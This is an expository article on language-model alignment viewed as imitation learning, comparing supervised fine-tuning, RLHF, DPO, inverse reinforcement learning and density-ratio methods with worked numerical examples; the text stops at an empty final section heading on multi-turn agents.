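# Language-model alignment as imitation learning, and whether inverse reinforcement learning improves on behaviour cloning

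## Language generation as a sequence of decisions, and the data used to align it

In pre-training, the first stage of its training, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Its developers then align it by training it further until it responds in the way they and its users want. The simplest method is to collect good responses to a range of prompts and train the model to predict those as well. Is there a better way to use those responses?

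Some researchers think a model can learn more from example responses than it does by learning to predict them. They would treat the responses as an expert's behaviour, infer what the expert was trying to achieve, and train the model to achieve that. Others reply that prediction already extracts everything the responses contain, or that useful extra information has to come from elsewhere, such as people who compare two responses. Both sides use terms from robotics and control, so those terms need defining first.

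### Writing as a chain of choices

Reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives scores for them, describes its problems as Markov decision processes. Such a process has states, actions, a transition rule that fixes what state follows an action, and a reward. Text generation fits this description easily. The state is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token $y_t$, and the transition appends the token to the text. The language model is the policy $\pi$, the rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, use a toy case. The state is "The color of the sky", the policy picks "is", the state becomes "The color of the sky is", and the policy picks "blue". This goes on until the policy picks a special end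 token or runs out of room. The probability of a whole response is the product of the choices:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In most robotics problems, nobody knows the transition rule. An engineer cannot predict exactly how a cup will slide when the gripper closes, so the robot has to learn by trying. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, class robotics, Atari games and StarCraft as RL tasks with unknown transitions, and board games and language as tasks with known ones. Language generation appends each new token to the existing text, so the same text and token always give the same result. Developers can therefore generate as many trial responses as their computing resources allow, without needing a simulator or risking damage to anything.

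The process is also irreversible. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as tree-structured, because a model can only add tokens and two texts that have diverged never become the same text again. While a driver who drifts out of a lane can steer back into it, a model that opens with a wrong claim can only add a correction, and the wrong claim stays in the state. The standard argument for letting a learner practise is that it encounters its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language unless the model has a way to backtrack.

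Tool use complicates the deterministic description. When a model calls a search engine, text the model did not write is added to the sequence, and the same query may return different results later. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) keeps the deterministic description only for tools that add no randomness.

The reward is the one component still missing. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the usual convention, in which every token receives zero reward until the end token, which receives a score for the complete response. Nothing in the process supplies that score, so it has to come from data.

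### Demonstrations, preference pairs and verifiers

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the model is meant to imitate. The demonstrator may be a person or a stronger model. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous draft that apologises and promises a new date. Some demonstrations already exist as a by-product of ordinary work. Sun and van der Schaar mention the diagnoses in patients' records and the dialogues of experienced customer-service staff.

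A preference pair adds a second response to the same prompt and marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. In the email example, the rejected response flippantly advises the student to say only that they were busy.

A verifier is a program or rule that checks whether an answer is correct, for example by running test cases on code or comparing a mathematics answer with a stored solution. Zeng and colleagues describe the scoring rule used in one reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A response earns 1 point for the right format and loses 1 for the wrong one. It earns 2 points if the answer fully matches the stored solution, loses 1.5 for a partial mismatch, and loses 2 if the program cannot find or read the answer. A verifier can score any response the model generates, but only on tasks where correctness can be checked, and qualities it does not check can get worse.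 DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained on rule-based rewards alone, mixed languages in its responses, and DeepSeek added later training stages with demonstrations and preferences to fix this.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the two directions of KL

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, to predict a set $\mathcal D$ of demonstrations. It minimises

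$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

At each position in a demonstration, training raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrator's next token, given the prompt and the demonstrator's text so far. In robotics the same procedure is called behaviour cloning, with camera images in place of text and steering commands in place of tokens.

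There is another way to read this loss. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence averages over draws from its first distribution, so the order matters. Forward KL puts the demonstrator first and averages over its responses, while reverse KL puts the model first and averages over the model's own. If $\pi^E$ is the demonstrator and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, the forward KL is $\mathbb E_{\pi^E}[\log\pi^E(y\mid x)]-\mathbb E_{\pi^E}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. Training cannot change the first term, and the second is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss. SFT therefore minimises forward KL, both over whole responses and over single tokens.

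A small example shows how much the direction can matter. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the demonstrator gives them probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The first and third are good answers, and the second is a slip. Suppose also that the student model is too limited to copy this pattern and can only produce a broad or a peaked distribution.

| Student | Its probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
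|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Peaked | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, and reverse KL is lower for the peaked one. The peaked student does badly on forward KL because it hardly ever writes the third response, which the demonstrator writes half the time. That response contributes $0.49\ln(0.49/0.05)\approx1.12$, and the other two terms are negative and bring the total down to 0.80. The broad student does badly on reverse KL because it makes the slip a third of the time, which contributes $0.33\ln(0.33/0.02)\approx0.94$. The literature calls forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) says that reverse KL "heavily penalises the student for allocating mass where the teacher's probability is low". The broad student keeps both good answers but often slips, while the peaked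 one rarely slips but has nearly lost a good answer, so which is better depends on what the developer wants.

The conflict exists only because neither student can match the demonstrator. As *RL Starts before RL* (2026) points out, both divergences have the same minimum for an unrestricted student, an exact copy of the demonstrator. Theorists call the demonstrator realizable when the student can represent it exactly, and misspecified otherwise. Even with a realizable demonstrator, training on the two objectives can produce different students if the data is finite or the optimiser is imperfect.

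Forward KL has a large practical advantage because a developer can estimate it from the demonstrations alone. Reverse KL requires the demonstrator's probability for a response that the model wrote, but human demonstrators provide only text. Sun and van der Schaar identify this as the main difficulty of the mode-seeking approach. Adversarial imitation avoids it by training a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses, and using its output in place of the missing probabilities.

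When the demonstrator is a language model, its probabilities are available, which gives more options for training. *RL Starts before RL* separates the choice of which model, teacher or student, writes the training text from the choice of which KL, forward or reverse, compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each point in that text. All four combinations are possible. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ties teacher-written text to forward KL and student-written text to reverse KL. This is the natural pairing for whole responses, because forward KL averages over the teacher's responses and reverse KL averages over the student's.

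The same paper shows that, with several teachers, forward KL leads to a weighted arithmetic average of their distributions, and reverse KL to a geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and two equally weighted teachers give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001. Its probability is 0.45 under the arithmetic average but about 0.03 under the rescaled geometric mean. When many people have written the demonstrations, one confident, mistaken teacher can therefore make a correct response very unlikely under reverse KL.

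### From preference pairs to a policy

Preference pairs do not contain scores, so a developer who wants scores needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

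Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. A reward model is a network that maps a prompt and a response to one number. Training makes the observed choices probable by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

Zeng and colleagues give a simple case where the assumption fails. Three people rank three responses from best to worst. The first person's order is 3, 1, 2, the second's is 2, 3, 1, and the third's is 1, 2, 3. Each person is consistent, yet majorities of two to one prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. No assignment of one number per response can reproduce these majority preferences. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for pooled raters but still use Bradley-Terry, as does most of the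 field.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the pieces together. The standard recipe, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, summarise it, starts with supervised fine-tuning, then has people compare pairs of responses from the resulting model, fits a reward model to their choices, and finally trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

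Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the responses.

This objective has an exact solution. With a little algebra it becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts, where

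$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy cannot affect $Z(x)$, so the best it can do is to equal $\pi^*$. In other words, the last step of RLHF is itself a reverse-KL problem with $\pi^*$ as the target, a point that Swamy and colleagues prove for policies of limited capacity too. The role of $\beta$ is easy to read off. If two responses differ by 1 in reward, $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of the better one by about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

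Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. The Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{510}$ responses of 100 tokens. Developers therefore approach $\pi^*$ by sampling responses, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the sum by a change of variables. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

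$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\Big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues substitute what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training in the place of $\pi^*$. Write $u_\theta(x,y)$ for the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that this policy gives the response, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it. The loss is then

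$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[u_\theta(x,y_w)-u_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The result is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed set of pairs, which requires no separate reward model and no sampling. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

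This derivation treats the whole response as one action, which RL researchers call a bandit problem. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) noted that RLHF learns a reward for whole responses but then optimises the policy token by token. They derived the DPO loss again, this time treating each token as an action, so the method does not depend on treating the response as a single action.

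### Inverse reinforcement learning and its origins

RLHF obtains its reward from comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) looks for one in the demonstrations themselves: it infers a reward under which the demonstrations score well, and trains the policy to maximise it. Zeng and colleagues write this as a likelihood problem with the same optimum as before,

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi^*_{r_\phi}(y\mid x)\big]$$

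where $\pi^*_{r_\phi}$ is the closed-form solution for a reward $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$. It is the SFT objective with one added requirement, that the policy be optimal for some reward in the chosen class. If that class has no limits, the requirement is empty, since the DPO rearrangement turns any policy into the optimum of the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Any advantage of inverse RL must then come from somewhere more specific, such as a reward model that cannot represent everything, or a training procedure that ends at a different policy.

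Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning are both decades older than language models. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a small neural network on simulated road images to steer a test vehicle. A later version, described in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned in about five minutes from watching a human driver. A good driver never shows the network how to get back from the edge of the road, so Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways to create fourteen extra views and corrected the steering direction for each. According to Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, Donald Michie coined the term behavioural cloning for feeding records of a skilled operator's actions to a learning program that produced a control strategy. Bain and Sammut (2001) acknowledge in *A Framework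 for Behavioural Cloning* that the first clones were brittle and hard to understand. Inverse reinforcement learning has a root in control theory in Kalman's 1964 paper "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?", which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell gave the first procedures in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where a person can show what they want but would struggle to write down how to trade speed against safety. The best-known success, recounted by Arora and Doshi (2018) in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, was a remote-controlled helicopter that performed advanced manoeuvres with a reward inferred from an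 expert pilot.

Inverse reinforcement learning was attractive because a learned reward might transfer to new settings. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a cloned driving policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, while a reward that captures why the driver turned may still be useful in another town. However, behaviour never determines a unique reward. Ng and Russell observed that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The KL penalty removes this degenerate case, because with zero reward the best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Some ambiguity remains, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

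### Two meanings of "offline" and "online"

Papers on alignment use "online" and "offline" for two different distinctions. Swamy and colleagues call a method online if it samples new responses from the model during training, and offline if it uses a fixed dataset. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) use the terms to distinguish whether the learner can consult the expert again. Their online learner acts, and the expert then says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, while their offline learner has only the expert's recorded behaviour.

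| Method | Samples new responses? | Consults the demonstrator again? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | no | no |
| DPO on fixed pairs | no | no |
| RLHF | yes | no |
| Inverse RL | yes, in most versions | no |
| Distillation on the student's own text | yes | yes |

Confusing the two senses of "online" does the most harm when discussing inverse RL. Inverse RL is online in the first sense but not in the second, because it has only the data an offline learner has. A theorem about the value of asking the expert again therefore does not by itself show whether inverse RL is worth the extra effort. Sun and van der Schaar argue for the first sense for language. They say a problem is online when the learner has access to the transition rule, which a language model always has, even when no annotator is available. "On-policy" is the less ambiguous term for training on responses that the current model has just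 generated.

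## The case that alignment is an imitation problem

If supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, then language-model developers have been doing imitation learning, mostly with its oldest method. Sun (2024) made this argument in a set of working notes, *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Sun and van der Schaar developed it into an approach they call alignment from demonstrations. On this view, an aligned model writes the same responses as a good demonstrator, with the same frequencies. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that RLHF is imitation too, with the chosen responses in preference pairs serving as the demonstrations.

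The mathematics of alignment from demonstrations is sound, but the argument about RLHF relies on a substitution that rarely holds in practice. Working through that substitution suggests that some of the benefit of preference data has little to do with imitation.

### Matching the demonstrator's responses

For any prompt, a demonstrator would write some responses often, others rarely and most never. Sun and van der Schaar take this whole distribution, $\pi^E(y\mid x)$, as the target.

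SFT already aims at this target, because its loss is the only part of forward KL that training can change. A response's probability is a product over tokens, and the logarithm turns it into a sum:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^E\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^E}\sum_t\Big[\log\pi^E(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Suppose the demonstrator writes a two-token response with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the model writes it with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The log ratio for the whole response is ln 4, the sum of ln 2 for each token. Because the log ratios add up in this way, SFT matches whole responses even though its loss is computed token by token.

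Every prefix $y_{<t}$ in the formula comes from the demonstrator, so SFT never trains the model to continue text it began itself. In robotics, this mismatch between training and use lets small errors build up, and Sun raises the same concern about language models.

Robotics researchers often match something slightly different, which is how often the demonstrator reaches each state and takes each action there. Sun applies this to text. A state contains all the earlier tokens, so the probability of reaching a particular state at position 50 depends on the first 49 choices. Summing over positions therefore counts early tokens many times and late ones only a few, which gives the SFT loss with weights that fall steadily from the start of the response to the end. Sun suggests that the weights can be read as a guard against compounding errors, since a mistake in the first sentence affects everything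 after it. The weights make no difference if the student can copy the demonstrator exactly, because it can then minimise every term at once.

Reverse KL is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi^E)$ over the model's own responses, and here a discriminator has to stand in for the demonstrator's unknown probabilities. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of demonstrations and model responses, and let $D(x,y)$ be its estimate of the probability that a response came from the demonstrator. At any particular response, the training objective is $\pi^E\log D+\pi_\theta\log(1-D)$, which is highest at

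$$D^*=\frac{\pi^E}{\pi^E+\pi_\theta},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\log\frac{\pi^E}{\pi_\theta}$$

If a perfect discriminator is 75% sure that a response came from the demonstrator, the demonstrator is three times as likely as the model to write it, and we can calculate this ratio without knowing either probability. Minimising reverse KL is then the same as maximising the discriminator's average log-odds on the model's own responses. The log-odds act as a reward inferred from demonstrations, so this is the adversarial form of inverse RL. The equivalence holds only for the version of the model whose responses trained the discriminator, so the discriminator has to be retrained as the model changes.

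Other divergences lead to other rewards. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, gives $-\log(1-D)$. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this rises whenever the log-odds rise, so both rewards rank any set of responses in the same order. A developer who samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one would choose the same response with either reward.

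Sun recommends SFT for closed-ended tasks, which have few good answers to cover, and adversarial methods for open-ended ones, especially when demonstrations are scarce. Sun supports the point about scarce demonstrations with imitation learning research outside language, so for language models it was a conjecture in 2024.

### Four advantages over preference data, as claimed

Sun and van der Schaar recommend demonstrations over preference pairs because demonstrations are less noisy, cost less, require no Bradley-Terry assumption, and can stay private. None of these reasons follows from the mathematics above, and some are more convincing than others.

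Sun and van der Schaar argue that preference data is noisy because both responses in a pair usually come from the same model. The two are often close in quality, and annotators may disagree or guess. They assert that demonstration data, by contrast, "always enjoys higher quality and less noise". But that depends on how people collect it, and a tired or careless writer could produce poor demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar also warn that demonstrations carry the biases of whoever wrote them.

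The cost argument compares demonstrations with an expensive kind of preference collection, in which annotators keep judging new responses as the model changes. Collecting a fixed set of preference pairs is cheaper. Sun's notes also record the field's usual assumption that ranking responses is much easier and cheaper than writing them. Demonstrations are cheap when they already exist, as with a hospital's records, or when a stronger model writes them. Otherwise someone has to pay an expert to write good answers.

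The objection to Bradley-Terry is the most developed of the four. Sun compares the model's use in chess ratings with its use on annotators' preferences. Prompts from different domains are not equally easy to judge, so putting all responses on one scale is a little like having a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Chess players are few and each plays many games, while a typical response appears in about one comparison. New results also correct chess ratings over time, but a fixed dataset supplies no new comparisons. Sun thinks a learned estimate of how hard each comparison is to judge might fix some of these problems.

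A discriminator needs none of these assumptions, but it learns whatever separates the demonstrator's text from the model's, and this need not be quality. Sun and van der Schaar warn that when the demonstrator is a different model or a person, word choice and formatting may be enough to tell the two apart. The reward would then favour the demonstrator's mannerisms.

The privacy argument is that a company can train on its own experts' responses without showing them to outside annotators. This is true for companies that have such responses. Sun and van der Schaar did not, and instead generated their demonstrations by sending prompts to GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface. Their prompts came from a public dataset and so exposed nothing private, but a hospital that needed a stronger model's help would have to share its data with an outside company, whether it was collecting demonstrations or preferences.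 OpenAI's content filter also reduced the demonstrations for the harmlessness task from a possible 42,500 to 25,600. A filter of this kind probably removes the prompts for which a developer most needs examples of good refusals.

Their experiments, on two small models, favoured demonstrations over preference pairs. But such a comparison depends heavily on who produced each kind of data, and GPT-4, which wrote the demonstrations, was a much stronger writer than the models that produced the preference pairs.

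### RLHF as imitation of the chosen responses

Xiao and colleagues argue that the standard RLHF recipe treats preference pairs as demonstrations, in two stages, although pairs and demonstrations look like different kinds of information.

They begin with the reward model. Take the policy that would be optimal for a reward $r_\phi$ when the KL penalty has strength $\beta=1$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_\phi}$. Now fit this policy to the chosen responses by behaviour cloning, that is, by minimising forward KL. The loss is

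$$\mathbb E_{(x,y_w)}\Big[-r_\phi(x,y_w)+\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)}\Big]$$

This has the same form as the inverse RL likelihood, with chosen responses as the data, and it contains the same sum over every possible response, which is impossible to compute. Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model in that sum with a distribution that puts half its weight on the chosen response and half on the rejected one. The sum then has two terms, and the loss becomes, up to a constant, $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, which is the standard Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model.

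The RL stage already minimises the reverse KL divergence to a target, which is the policy fitted in the first stage. RLHF therefore learns a target by forward KL and then copies it by reverse KL. If both stages succeed perfectly, the model writes the chosen responses as often as they appear in the data.

The weak step is the replacement of the reference model, a distribution over an astronomical number of responses, with a distribution over only two. One of these two is the response whose reward the loss is designed to raise. Xiao and colleagues fairly describe this choice as one that "yields RLHF in practice", but that means they picked the approximation because it leads to the known answer. Their formal result also covers only $\beta=1$.

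Xiao and colleagues ask why, if RLHF aims at the distribution of chosen responses, we shouldn't just run SFT on those responses, which has the same target and is far simpler. They answer that the two methods would agree only with complete data and unlimited computation. Without these, SFT is mode-covering and RLHF is mode-seeking, and they think mode-seeking suits alignment better.

### Direct imitation learning

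Xiao and colleagues then drop RLHF and start from reverse KL directly. Write $\pi_c$ for the distribution of chosen responses. The aim is to minimise $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_c)$, and as before the target's probabilities are unknown. Adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the average gives

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_c)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\rho^*(x,y)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \rho^*=\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

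The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with $\beta=1$ and the logarithm of a density ratio as the reward. A response that appears among the chosen responses three times as often as the reference model writes it has a reward of ln 3. None of this uses the Bradley-Terry model.

The next job is to estimate $\rho^*$ from samples. Statisticians have long known how to do this without estimating either distribution separately. One way is to make a function $\rho_\phi$ match $\rho^*$ as closely as possible in squared error, averaged over the reference model's responses:

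$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\rho^*-\rho_\phi)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho_\phi^2\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_c}\big[\rho_\phi\big]+\text{constant}$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown ratio $\rho^*$ because, by definition, weighting the reference model's responses by $\rho^*$ gives the distribution of chosen responses. Squared error is one of the Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function lies above its tangent line. The same substitution works for all of them, and Xiao and colleagues try three.

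Their last step borrows the change of variables from DPO. The best policy for the reward $\log\rho^*$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\rho^*$, which is simply $\pi_c$ and already sums to one, so no normalising constant gets in the way. The ratio $\rho_\theta=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can therefore take the place of $\rho_\phi$, and the policy learns the ratio itself:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DIL}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[-\rho_\theta(x,y_w)+\tfrac12\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)^2\Big]$$

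This is direct imitation learning (DIL), a supervised loss with no discriminator, no sampling during training and no $\beta$ to tune. The first term makes the chosen response more likely than under the reference model. The second makes the rejected response less likely, and its effect weakens as the ratio approaches zero.

The derivation starts from minimising reverse KL, but the final loss is the squared error between ratios. An unrestricted student reaches the same optimum with either objective, but one that cannot match the target may not, so the mode-seeking argument that motivated the method does not automatically apply to the final loss.

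The other change is larger. The squared term should be averaged over the reference model's responses, but the DIL loss averages it over rejected responses. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this substitution. They say they could have used both responses in each pair, but preferred the rejected ones because they wanted to make those less likely.

DPO can be derived similarly. Contrastive predictive coding, a technique from representation learning, trains a scoring function to distinguish a chosen response from one generated by the reference model. The optimal score is $\log\rho^*$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Replacing the score with the policy's log ratio, $\log\rho_\theta$, gives the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l))$.

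More exactly, it gives the DPO loss for $\beta=1$. Xiao and colleagues print the result with a general $\beta$, but any other value changes the target, because the loss then reaches its minimum when $\rho_\theta$ is proportional to $\rho^*$ raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting and one that Xiao and colleagues tried for their DPO baseline, a response that the data favour by 3 to 1 ends up favoured by 59,049 to 1, so the model greatly exaggerates the preference in the data instead of imitating it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the older correspondence between DPO and RLHF is also conditional, because it depends on an implicit assumption.

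### When rejected responses stand in for the reference model

A simple example shows how much the substitution matters. Suppose a reference model answers a certain question well half the time and badly the other half. A developer samples two responses for each comparison, and an annotator always picks a good one if there is one. A quarter of the pairs contain two good answers, a quarter contain two bad ones, and half contain one of each. The chosen responses are therefore good 75% of the time and the rejected ones 25%. A model that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would answer well 75% of the time.

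The table gives the result of training an unrestricted model to the exact minimum of each of the three DIL losses. Each loss is minimised twice, once with a fresh sample from the reference model as the second response, as the derivation requires, and once with the rejected response, as in DIL.

| Ratio estimator | Loss on chosen response | Loss on second response | Good answers, fresh sample | Good answers, rejected response |
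|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $-\rho$ | $\rho^2/2$ | 75% | 100% |
| Logistic | $\log(1+1/\rho)$ | $\log(1+\rho)$ | 75% | 85% |
| Unnormalised KL | $-\log\rho$ | $\rho$ | 75% | 87% |

All three recover the chosen distribution when given fresh samples, as expected from the theory, but overshoot it by different amounts when given rejected responses. DPO with $\beta=1$ behaves the same way. It gives 75% if the second response is an independent sample from the reference model, and 100% with real pairs, because the good answer wins every comparison with a bad one and the loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens.

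Overshooting is welcome here because the annotator was right. But the improvement beyond 75% came from knowing which responses were rejected, not from imitating the chosen ones.

The unnormalised-KL version makes the point most sharply. If the second response really is a sample from the reference model, the average of its loss is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho_\theta\big]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1$$

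whatever the model does. Only $-\log\rho_\theta$ on the chosen responses is left, and this is the SFT loss plus a constant. So under the assumption that justifies it, this form of DIL is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If it does better than SFT in practice, the rejected responses must be contributing something that fair samples from the reference model would not.

The datasets in Xiao and colleagues' experiments do not closely match the assumption. In UltraFeedback, the main dataset, different models wrote four responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and a random one of the other three became the rejected response. The reference models, fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, did not generate the pairs they were trained on. In the dialogue experiments, the reference model had already gone through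 SFT on the chosen responses. To the extent that SFT had worked, $\rho^*$ was close to 1 everywhere, so the model had little left to learn by imitation.

Xiao and colleagues also replace each response's log-probability with its average per token, to stop length from dominating. This is sensible, because the ratio for a long response can be enormous. But $\rho_\theta$ is then no longer a ratio of response probabilities, and the argument that the solution normalises itself no longer applies to the loss they trained with. DIL still beat DPO on the benchmarks they report, but the explanation that it won by imitating better is in doubt.

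### Repairing the assumption

A more careful account of where the data come from can remove the substitution. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, imagine that the reference model writes responses and annotators label each one, separately, as preferred or not. The reference model is then a mixture of the two groups,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=\alpha\,p^++(1-\alpha)\,p^-$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the distributions of preferred and non-preferred responses, and $\alpha$ is the share that annotators prefer. Their method estimates the ratio $p^-/p^+$ with a Bregman divergence and uses the mixture formula to convert it into a policy. It needs neither pairs nor the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the policy converges to $p^+$ as the data grow, provided that $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the condition will often fail.

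The method also proved unstable. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the ratio $p^-/p^+$, which has no upper limit and becomes very large where preferred responses are very rare. Higuchi and Suzuki had controlled this growth by applying another function to each part of the loss, but Takahashi and colleagues observe that doing so removes the convergence guarantee. They instead estimate $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. Their loss is $(1+\alpha)\log(1+\rho_\theta)-\log\rho_\theta$ on a preferred response and $(1-\alpha)\log(1+\rho_\theta)$ on a non-preferred one.

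Setting $\alpha$ to zero in these expressions gives exactly the logistic form of DIL. Treating rejected responses as samples from the reference model therefore amounts to assuming that the reference model never writes a response anyone would prefer, which is a strange assumption for a model that has already gone through SFT.

When both responses in a pair come from the reference model, half of all responses are chosen, so $\alpha$ is one half and the ceiling of $1/\alpha$ is 2. Perfect imitation of the chosen responses can therefore at most double the probability of anything the reference model writes. A good answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time would appear at most 2% of the time, however strongly annotators liked it. RLHF and DPO with a small $\beta$ can raise a response's probability by much more than this, and developers use them partly for that reason.

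*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) avoids the problem differently. It applies Bregman divergences to the ratio of the probability that an annotator would have preferred the other response to the probability of the observed preference. Each pair in the dataset is then a valid sample, and the method needs no substitute for the reference model. However, it does need pairs, which Higuchi and Suzuki's method does not. Density ratios have also spread to safety training, where *BSO* (2026) describes alignment itself as density-ratio matching.

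### Agents that act over many turns

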